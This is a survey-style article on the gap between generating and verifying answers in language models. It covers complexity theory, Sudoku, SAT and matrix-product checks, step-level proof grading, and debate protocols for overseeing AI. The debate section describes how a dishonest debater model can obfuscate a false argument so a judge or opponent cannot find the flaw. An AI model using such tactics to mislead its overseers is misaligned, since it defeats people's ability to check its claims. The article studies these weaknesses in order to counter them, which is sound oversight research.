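Suppose a model checks every clause of a 400-clause formula but misjudges each one 0.5% of the time, independently. It gets all 400 right only 13% of the time, so it rejects 87% of correct assignments. But it almost never accepts an assignment that makes one clause false, because it would have to misjudge exactly that clause and no other. A second model judges clauses perfectly but reads only half of them. It accepts every correct assignment, along with half of the assignments that make one clause false.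 If the solver is 60% accurate and each of its wrong answers makes one clause false, 99.7% of the answers the first model accepts are correct, compared with 75% for the second. With more computing time, resampling can make up for the first model's misjudgments but not for the clauses the second model skips.

### Checking and solving again

A verifier can also ignore the certificate, solve the problem itself and compare the two answers. If the problem has several correct answers, it will reject any that differ from its own. Even if there is only one correct answer, a model that solves the puzzle 20% of the time would accept that answer only about 20% of the time, whereas a model that checked the certificate could accept it nearly every time.

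Solving the problem again can still be a good filter, because two independent attempts rarely make the same mistake. If the model's second attempt is correct 20% of the time and matches a given wrong answer 1% of the time, the filter accepts correct answers twenty times as often as wrong ones. The filter gets worse when the solver and the verifier tend to make the same mistakes, which may happen when a model checks its own work.

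A positive verifier gain therefore doesn't prove that a model used the certificate. A true positive rate far above the model's solving rate would be better evidence. The clearest case is a model that reliably judges answers to problems it can't solve at all.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token (a word or part of a word). Each layer can run many computations in parallel, but the number that a single pass can run in sequence stays the same however large the problem is.

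Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with the class TC<sup>0</sup>, the set of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates for "and", "or" and majority vote. *SEVerA* (2026) summarises the known result that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit can compute.

Many certificate checks fit within this limit. For example, a circuit can evaluate all the clauses of a formula in parallel and then combine the results with "and". Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* to argue that checking a deduction should be easier for a transformer than finding one. They represent deductions as a graph whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose arrows are valid inference steps. A solution is a path from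 the premises to the final conclusion.

Checking a proposed path of five steps takes five look-ups, one for each arrow. None depends on the result of another, so the check is in TC<sup>0</sup>. To find a path, the solver must work out which points it can reach from the premises. That problem is complete for the class NL, which most theorists believe contains problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>. If some steps need several premises at once, the search is as hard as any problem in P.

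The argument assumes that these classes differ, which nobody has proved. The claim that a transformer can carry out every TC<sup>0</sup> check also assumes that the network can grow wider as the input gets longer, whereas a trained model has a fixed width. The graph must also be in the prompt or in the model's memory. A model that has memorised a simple graph could equally have memorised the best next step between every pair of points, and then it could find a path without searching.

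The argument's most doubtful assumption is that the verifier can look up whether a step is valid. In a real proof, deciding whether one line follows from the last may be the hardest part of the check. Feng and colleagues' experiments don't test the argument, because their verifiers score an answer by the probability they assign to its text, without checking for invalid steps.

Written reasoning changes the comparison between solving and checking, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input and adds another pass through the layers. *SEVerA* describes a construction in which each step of the output records a Turing machine's current state, the symbols it is reading and the direction in which it moves. With enough steps, a suitable transformer can run any algorithm. For example, it can search a graph by writing down the points it has reached, examining each arrow at most once.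 It can then find a path as well as check one, although checking takes fewer steps. For an NP-complete problem, as far as anyone knows, the difference in length can be enormous.

### Checks that training does not teach

These results concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this difference using plans in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. A plan is a list of actions meant to reach a goal, and it is valid if each action is allowed when its turn comes and the goal is met after the last one.

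Small transformers were trained from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions, each labeled correct or incorrect, and then tested on plans of 101 to 200 actions. The models gave their verdicts without written reasoning.

In one set of plans, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. Under strict rules, a plan may add red only to a bag without red, and remove red only from a bag that has some. The model can then tell whether a bag contains red by counting additions and removals. Under looser rules, a plan may add red twice, and the second addition has no effect. Counting then gives wrong answers, so the model has to find the last action that added red to that bag or removed it. As plans grew longer, accuracy stayed high under the strict rules but fell under the looser ones.

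Sarrof and colleagues had predicted this difference. They proved that an idealised training procedure finds a check that works at any length if a certain kind of counting program can express that check, and they showed that for some checks no such program exists. They also cite an earlier proof that a restricted type of transformer can represent the check for the whole class of problems that includes the looser rules. So a suitable network exists, but training on short plans didn't produce one that worked on long plans.

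In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light on a five-by-five grid switches that light and its neighbours on or off, and the goal is to turn every light off. Models that had to track these changes performed no better than chance. Sarrof and colleagues then split each press into separate actions, one for each on/off pattern of the lights it affects. Pressing a corner light, which has two neighbours, became eight actions. With the plans rewritten this way, the models generalised perfectly to longer plans of the same game.

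In the rewritten version, each action also states which of the affected lights were on. This makes the plan a more detailed certificate, which the model can check by counting. The result suggests that a solver can make its answers easier to check by stating the situation at each step. A model that reasons in writing could also work out those states itself, but the small models in this experiment had no chance to do so. Sarrof and colleagues cite mixed evidence on larger language models. One study found them better at verifying plans than at generating them, though poor at both, while another found that they struggled to verify their own plans.

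### The Sudoku experiment

Song and colleagues tested a certificate that needs very little work to check. They gave models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, each with a single solution. A completed grid is correct if it keeps the given digits and every row, column and two-by-two box contains the digits 1 to 4. The models reasoned in writing both when solving and when checking. The table shows some of the results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

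| Model | Solver accuracy | Generation-verification gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 points |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 1.57% | 0.22 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 2.67% | 0.07 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02% | 1.23 |

Only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, had a useful gap. Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the model was still far from a reliable checker. If all the puzzles were equally hard for it, these figures would mean that it was only 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. A program that checked the twelve groups and the given digits would accept no wrong grids. The gap also doesn't show how the model reached its verdicts, since it could have achieved some of the improvement by solving the puzzles again.

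A lack of correct grids would explain the small models' near-zero gaps only if their correct grids came from very few puzzles. If the puzzles were equally hard, even an accuracy of 0.66% would give at least one correct grid in 128 attempts on 57% of them. A good verifier would then have had correct grids to select.

The result surprised Song and colleagues because several of the same small models could improve their answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen-2 7B, for example, had a gap of about two points on those problems when it checked in writing. Song and colleagues guessed that the models had seen many worked checks of mathematics in their training data but few of Sudoku, and that small models couldn't make up for this by reasoning. They acknowledged that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

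The prompts included explicit guidelines for checking, so the small models probably knew the rules but had trouble carrying out the procedure. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Qwen-1.5 72B is the same size as Qwen-2 72B yet had a gap of only 1.23 points. Qwen-2 72B was also the better model in general, so its advantage may not have come from seeing more Sudoku.

### A model that checks what it cannot solve

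If the guess is right, a small model should be able to learn a certificate check from suitable examples. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, provide evidence that one can, although they were investigating something else. Their subject was reward models, which score answers during training. An *explicit* reward model adds a small output layer to a language model and reads a score from it. An *implicit* reward model calculates the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* from the language model's own probabilities:

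$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the trained model, π<sub>ref</sub> is usually the same model before this training, and β is a positive constant. Raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to produce that answer. Implicit reward models tend to judge less accurately than explicit ones, and one suggested reason was that they have to learn to solve problems as well as check answers.

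Razin and colleagues proved that they don't. Let *C(x)* be the set of correct answers to *x*. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one while its chance of producing a correct answer satisfies

$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

To see why, suppose we multiply the probability of every correct answer by e<sup>δ/β</sup>, leave the wrong answers unchanged, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Rescaling shifts every score for that prompt by the same amount, so correct answers still score δ higher than wrong ones. If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7. A model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem could then rank every right answer above every wrong one and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of solving it.

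The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it. It also holds for any task that divides answers into right and wrong, even when the answers are very hard to check, so we can't use it to predict which tasks give models a verification advantage.

The accompanying experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a graph exactly once. Finding one is NP-hard. To check one, the verifier confirms that every point appears once and that each point is connected to the next, and the last to the first. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of orderings of a graph's points, where only one ordering in each pair formed a Hamiltonian cycle.

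On the test graphs, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. The implicit model produced no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on, so it can't have been judging the answers by solving the problems itself. Both models scored each answer without written reasoning, which fits the idea that a transformer can check many connections at once.

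A model with one billion parameters learned to judge certificates after training on examples, which makes the guess about Sudoku more plausible. In one respect, the test was easier than filtering a solver's answers, because the model only had to rank the cycle above the other ordering. If that ordering had many missing connections, a model could detect the problem by checking only a few consecutive pairs. On ordinary preference data, Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models depended heavily on the exact wording of answers and usually did worse than explicit ones when the answers had been paraphrased or translated. High accuracy on familiar examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the full procedure. Training small models on labelled Sudoku grids and then measuring the gap again would test Song and colleagues' guess directly.

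### Newer models and the matrix product

Lu and colleagues included Sudoku, 3-SAT and matrix multiplication in their later comparison of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sudoku and 3-SAT were among the tasks with the larger verifier gains. Yet the strongest reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check while they solve. If a model has already used the certificate to correct itself, a second check by the same model can add less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. However, counting these phrases doesn't establish whether the checks were sound.

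Matrix multiplication was not among the tasks with larger gains. Lu and colleagues say that Sudoku and 3-SAT take exponential time to solve and polynomial time to check, whereas verifying a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". However, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for verifying matrix products in 1977.

Suppose a solver claims that the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The obvious check is to multiply them again, which takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications by the school method. Freivalds' check instead picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares it with *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two results always match. For example, take

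$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right entry of *C* should be 12. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (0, 3) and *A(Br)* is (6, 12), but *Cr* is (6, 13), so the check detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), *A(Br)* and *Cr* are both (4, 10), so the check misses the error.

Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, explains why a wrong product passes at most half the time. Suppose an entry of *C* is wrong, and every element of *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies it. Changing that element from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the sides can't match for both values. Ten independent trials therefore accept a wrong product less than once in a thousand times. Drawing the elements of *r* from a larger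 set of numbers makes each trial more reliable.

Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications in total.

| Matrix size | Multiplying again | One trial | Ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 27 | 270 |
| 10 × 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 × 100 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The advantage appears only for large enough matrices. For the small ones that a model can multiply in writing, repeating the multiplication may make more sense. The check also saves nothing when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, as *Maverick* (2026) notes, because it then takes about as much work as the original calculation.

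For large matrices, Freivalds' check takes fewer steps than the fastest known method of multiplication. It needs only about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but it has a small risk of error. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents a multiplication method whose work grows roughly as *n*<sup>9/4</sup>. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint arguing that no method can have a smaller exponent, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the machine-checked proof is only partial. Chen proves that a check which uses no randomness and is never wrong has the same exponent as multiplication.

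If models check matrix products by multiplying again, their gains should be small, whether or not they could have used the shortcut. Their verdicts alone don't show which method they use. The length of their written reasoning would give a clue, since it should grow roughly as *n*<sup>2</sup> for Freivalds' check and *n*<sup>3</sup> for multiplying again. Planted errors would give another clue, since a model that always chose a vector of ones would be comparing row sums and would miss two swapped entries in the same row.

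A model can also take part in the check without knowing the procedure. In a protocol from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier draws a random vector and asks for the three matrix-vector products. A program then recomputes them with exact arithmetic, and the check passes only if the replies are correct and the two sides match.

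## Locality of errors: when one small flaw settles the verdict

A verifier can reject a long proof as soon as it finds one bad line, but it usually has to read the whole proof before accepting it, because most long proofs have no shorter certificate of correctness.

An error can be "local" in two senses: it can be easy to show, so that anyone who sees a short excerpt can tell it is wrong, or it can be confined to one place, with everything around it sound. A division by zero on page 31 of a 50-page proof is local in both senses. A reader can confirm the error quickly once someone points to the line, but may have to read 31 pages to find it. Checking is easier when an error is easy to show but harder when it is confined to one place, because a reader would find a mistake sooner if it appeared on every page.

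A witness of error is a short object that proves an answer wrong, such as a counterexample, a failing test or two lines that contradict each other. Some errors don't appear in any single line. For example, every statement in a proof by cases can be true, and the proof can still fail because it leaves out a case. The witness can still be short, such as one number that none of the cases covers, but the critic has to come up with it because it isn't in the text.

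### Rejecting takes one flaw, accepting takes every step

Under the grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the grader stops at the first faulty step and gives full marks only if every step is correct and justified.

Small error rates add up under such a rule, as they did for the 400-clause formula. If a verifier passes each sound step with 99% probability, independently of the others, it passes a sound 50-step proof about 60% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). To pass 95% of such proofs, it would have to pass 99.9% of sound steps.

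Suppose that each flawed proof has one bad step, which the verifier detects 80% of the time. It accepts a flawed proof only if it misses that step and raises no false alarm elsewhere. The table assumes a solver that is right 60% of the time.

| Steps in the proof | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Share of all proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
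| 10 | 90% | 18% | 62% | 88% |
| 50 | 61% | 12% | 41% | 88% |
| 200 | 13% | 3% | 9% | 88% |

The last column stays the same because false alarms remove sound and flawed proofs at nearly the same rate. The verifier rejects more sound proofs when proofs are longer, but the proofs it accepts are just as likely to be sound.

A verifier can also reject a flawed proof by luck. One that never detects the bad step still rejects 39% of flawed 50-step proofs, because it wrongly flags a correct step.

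Rejecting a step only when two independent checks both flag it reduces false alarms but misses more errors. A verifier that does this passes 99.5% of sound 50-step proofs, but it catches the bad step only 64% of the time, and the share of accepted proofs that are sound falls to 81%. Where a witness exists, such as a counterexample, asking for it works better. A sound step has no genuine counterexample, so reliably checking the witness removes false alarms and keeps the real detections.

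### Spreading an error so that spot checks find it

Reading a few random lines is a poor way to find a single bad one, since three lines chosen from 50 will include it only 6% of the time. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by making errors less local. The solver rewrites its certificate in a longer form in which any error affects a large share of the text.

A simple code can spread one error across many places. It encodes a string of bits by listing the parity of every subset of its positions, with 0 for an even number of ones and 1 for an odd number. The string 101 has eight such subsets and becomes 01011010. Changing the middle bit gives 111, which becomes 01110001 and differs from the first list in four of eight places. However long the strings are, the lists for two different strings of the same length differ in exactly half their places, so the chance of missing the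 difference in ten random comparisons is less than one in a thousand.

This code is far too long to be practical, since a string of 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets, but much shorter codes exist. A full construction must also check that the text is a proper encoding and that the certificate inside it meets the problem's constraints. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem guarantees that every problem in NP has such a construction with an encoding of polynomial length. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which reading just three random bits of the encoding gives a meaningful check. Repeating the check makes a missed error as unlikely as one wishes.

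The PCP theorem needs an exact definition of a correct step. People have to use judgment to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and nobody has a formula for that judgment. Complexity theorists model such judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle.

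Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the difficulty and offer a partial solution. The verifier has to check every one of the oracle's answers if the result depends on all of them, but spot checks are enough if the result survives a small share of wrong answers. Suppose a result rests on 10,000 human judgments that a model has predicted, and the verifier checks 300 of them at random. If one wrong prediction can change the result, the verifier finds it only 3% of the time, but if changing the result takes more than 1% wrong predictions, the verifier finds at least one of them 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to stop the model from substituting easier questions for the ones the task calls for.

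Chen and colleagues suggest building in this tolerance for error through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes in human judgment, but it doesn't help with an ordinary proof, where a single invalid step can leave the conclusion unproved.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate gives the work of finding the error to a second model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge directly. The simplest protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues has three stages:

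1. One model writes out every step of its work.
2. Its opponent names one step as wrong.
3. A judge checks that step and nothing else.

If the work is sound, any step the opponent names will pass the judge's check. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the opponent can find it by doing the computation itself and comparing the results line by line. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, no matter how long the work is, but the opponent may do as much work as the solver. The protocol reduces the judge's work by having a second model find the errors, which are then easy to show.

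The same idea works when judgments are a matter of degree. In one example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because it predicts that 75% of human raters would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the judge asks raters about that study alone, and the model wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close to 75%. The guarantee weakens if small errors in such predictions can change the final result.

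Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. They consider a computation made of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. For a computation with *s* gates, the judge reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}$$

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more for its two inputs and its output. No protocol can do much better, because the judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. However, the bound counts only the bits the judge reads, and it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

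The solver has to write every step in a form that a person could judge, which is a practical obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about extending this work, notes that such a transcript may be far longer than the model's own reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full transcript has a million steps. If the opponent picks one of the 1,000 steps and the model explains only that one, the debate needs just 2,000. This is called recursive debate, and it can continue for many levels.

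### Obfuscated arguments

In recursive debate, a model must choose which step of its opponent's argument to challenge before seeing how the opponent would justify that step. A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false.

An error can be confined to one place and easy to demonstrate, but still hard to find. When a number *N* is the product of two large primes, a quick test can prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that *N* is prime can divide the claim into 100 smaller ones, that *N* has no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on up to its square root. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent knows this but would have to factor *N* to say which, and a random choice is right only 1% of the time. Anyone who has the factor can expose the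 false claim with one division.

The judge can't just side with the debater who claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. In earlier experiments where people debated physics problems, dishonest debaters could often build long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate, and judges couldn't reliably tell these from honest arguments.

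Writing out the full transcript avoids the problem but gives up the savings from recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the opponent test whether the other debater can solve problems of the relevant kind. For the factoring argument, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask which range contains the smaller one. A debater who can't answer had no basis for its claims about *N*. The opponent doesn't need to be able to factor to set this test, because it chose the primes. The approach works only if somebody can make similar problems with known solutions, and according to the post, it succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

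In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) design a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If *N*'s smaller factor is equally likely to be in either of two ranges, the estimator can give 50% to the claim that each range contains no factor. The prover can't say which probability is too low without factoring *N*, so the argument fails. The estimator needs roughly as much computing power as the prover.

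This protection makes some honest arguments fail too. The estimator can set its probabilities slightly too low, and the prover can't exploit this. If an argument needs 100 independent claims to hold, lowering each from 100% to 99% cuts the probability of the conclusion to 37%. Honest provers are therefore guaranteed to win only with *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong. Long chains of necessary steps, where one flaw settles the verdict, are the most likely to be rejected this way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

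All of these debate protocols also assume that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic.

### Judging critiques instead of answers

The theory leaves open how often trained models find errors and how well others can judge what they find. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test around both in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They call a domain *witness-admitting* if its wrong answers have witnesses checkable from a short excerpt. Mathematics and code mostly qualify, but matters of taste don't, and neither do claims that something exists when no example is given.

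Under the Critique-Resilient Benchmarking protocol, an answer counts as correct if no critic raises an objection that the judges uphold. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models could attack the question or its author's answer, and one successful attack removed the question. For each surviving question, the model that wrote it checked every other model's answer and either accepted the answer or stated a specific error. The two models briefly debated each alleged error, and the remaining models judged the objection. If the judges disagreed, a person with a master's degree or doctorate decided.

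Critics were also allowed to object that an answer left out steps needed to check it. This matters for locality because an excerpt can show an error only if the solver wrote down the faulty reasoning.

The resulting ranking of models agreed well with their scores in mathematics competitions. To compare solving with judging, Marro and colleagues treated the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. By this standard, the eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but they judged between 88% and 96% of critiques correctly. GPT-3.5 had the lowest score for answers, 16%, but scored 95% for critiques.

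Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. Their figures don't establish this, because nearly all the critiques in the main experiment were valid. The automated judges upheld 566 and rejected only 10. If the critiques in the comparison with GPT-5.4 were similar, a model that endorsed all of them would also have agreed with GPT-5.4 nearly every time. One published example suggests that GPT-3.5 sometimes misunderstood the task. The other judges upheld a critique of an answer that confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, but GPT-3.5 rejected it on the grounds that the model that wrote the answer had admitted the mistake. A fair test would need many invalid critiques that look convincing.

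To gauge how often errors escaped the critics, Marro and colleagues also compared pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had proved wrong. In 4.2% of the pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. The share was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These figures understate the missed errors, since two wrong answers can agree.

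### Judging every step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on errors that people had already located. They gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent about 90 minutes grading each solution, and reviewers checked the grades in three rounds. They marked 58% of the steps correct.

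Each of the three models then judged the steps in its own solutions. On all but a few problems, its verdicts matched the annotators' more often than its steps were correct. A model that accepted every step would have matched the annotators only as often as its steps were correct, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

The verdicts on the full set of solutions show that this is a low standard. Llama-3.3-70B caught only 10% of the wrong steps, yet about 61% of its verdicts were right, three points more than it would have scored by accepting every solution. GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps, and about 88% of its verdicts were right.

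The grading rules also make judging look easier than solving. A step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier error, even if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose the fourth of ten steps is wrong and the rest depend on it. The solver scores 30%. A verifier that accepts the first three steps and catches the error in the fourth can reject the other six without examining them and score 100%.

Counting whole solutions avoids this problem. A solution is correct if all its steps are, and 42 of the 200 met that standard. The counts below come from the published rates. In the last column, a verifier succeeds only if the first step it rejected was also the first step the annotators marked as wrong.

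| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First error located (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 126 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 26 | 6 |

GPT-5 did well as a filter. Of the 46 solutions it accepted, 78% were correct, compared with 21% of the full set. This is better evidence of a verification advantage than the step comparison. The weaker verifiers failed by accepting too many solutions.

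Even GPT-5 often rejected a flawed solution without locating its first error. In 41 of its 148 correct rejections, it either flagged an earlier step that was sound or missed the error and flagged a later step. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to discard bad solutions, but it does if a person reads the model's critique and checks only the flagged step.

The results also show that false alarms are not independent. GPT-5 passed 94% of correct steps, and solutions averaged about nine steps. If its false alarms had been scattered at random, it would have accepted about 58% of correct solutions of that length. It accepted 86%, so the calculation for long proofs is too pessimistic here. Many of the false alarms must have been in solutions that were flawed anyway.

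Repeated checks don't necessarily remove mistakes. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B judge each solution several times with little reasoning and took a majority vote on every step. Up to 16 votes brought no meaningful improvement. Longer reasoning raised the model's score from 60 to 71 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines its true positive and true negative rates. They suggest that checking steps is a sequential task, so quick parallel attempts can't replace longer reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the attempts repeated the same mistakes.

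Some of the missed errors were omissions. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted one solution that handled only the case where a certain whole number was odd, and another that proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

Suppose a solver is given a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and writes that its length and width add up to 20, when they should add up to 10. The solver then picks a length of 12 and a width of 8, and some lines later calculates a perimeter of 40. A checker can reject the solution by spotting either the mistake in the first line or the contradiction at the end, but the solver needs to know about the first-line mistake to fix it.

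*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a general weakness of verifiers that go through a solution in order. A wrong step may look plausible until its consequences appear, so the first step a verifier rejects can come well after the one that caused the trouble. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem in its instructions. The model sees its reasoning as a numbered list and is told to name the first step it can't justify from the problem and the earlier verified steps, not the step where the failure becomes visible. As its title indicates, the paper finds that this structure helps models locate their own errors.

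Judging a step may also require more than the steps around it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARBOR* that methods that look for local signs of trouble, such as a step resembling the one before it, miss what the step contributes to the solution. For example, repeating a calculation is useful only if its result is still in doubt. Their method keeps a tree of what the reasoning has established, checked or abandoned. They find that the state of the tree before a step helps distinguish steps where reasoning fails from similar ones where it could have failed but didn't. An excerpt used to check a step therefore has to include everything the step relies on, which may be spread over many pages in long reasoning.

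Recognizing a flaw may also require knowledge from outside the text. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested models on 21 difficult proofs, ten of them invalid. A single check of the whole proof caught eight of the invalid ones. The two it missed contained false claims about mathematics the model didn't know, presented in a rigorous and plausible form. If a step cites a false lemma, everything after it may follow correctly, and a reader who doesn't know whether the lemma is true will see no sign of the error in the text.

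## Dependence on stored knowledge

A verifier depends on outside knowledge even more when checking the answer to a simple factual question than when checking a proof with a false lemma. If a model answers that a treaty dates from 1951, the verifier has no steps or calculations to check, so without other sources it has to rely on memory.

Song and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that checking an answer should be no easier for a model than producing one when the question needs only stored knowledge. They argued that a model can answer a trivia question only if its training included the fact, and that judging an answer would add little because it requires the same fact.

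Checking may need less knowledge than answering if models often store facts only partially or weakly. For example, a model that has stored only that the treaty dates from the early 1950s can't give the year, but it can reject 1974. The hypothesis leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a model either has a fact or lacks it.

### Filtering answers to trivia questions

Song and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of queries people typed into Google. As in their other tests, each model judged its own sampled answers, and here it gave one-word verdicts without written reasoning. For each question, the researchers kept the 20% of answers that the model rated most likely to be correct. The table compares the resulting gaps with those from the same method on grade-school mathematics.

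| Model | Accuracy on trivia | Gap on trivia | Gap on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 points | 3.39 points |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 5.27 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | 4.66 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | 2.38 |

The largest model got more than half of the trivia questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, but filtering added less than a third of a point. One-word verdicts can't fully explain the small gain, because filtering with them improved the same models' answers in mathematics. Across all 21 models and two ways of setting the cut-off, the change in trivia accuracy from filtering ranged from −2.31 to 0.79 points.

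Poor judgment may not be the only cause, since a filter has little to choose between if a model gives the same answer in nearly every attempt.

### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody can tell how often a particular real fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote each fact in ten differently worded sentences and trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

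The training text contained only statements. After each training pass, the researchers asked the models to answer questions about the facts and to judge proposed answers. They asked both whether each proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to agree wouldn't be mistaken for knowledge.

In all four families, the models could judge the facts before they could state them. For a time, their verdicts were well above chance, but their direct answers were almost never right. More training usually closed this gap, sooner in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini never closed it. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily throughout without showing when the gap opened or closed.

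The gap reappeared when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The ability to judge held up best in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

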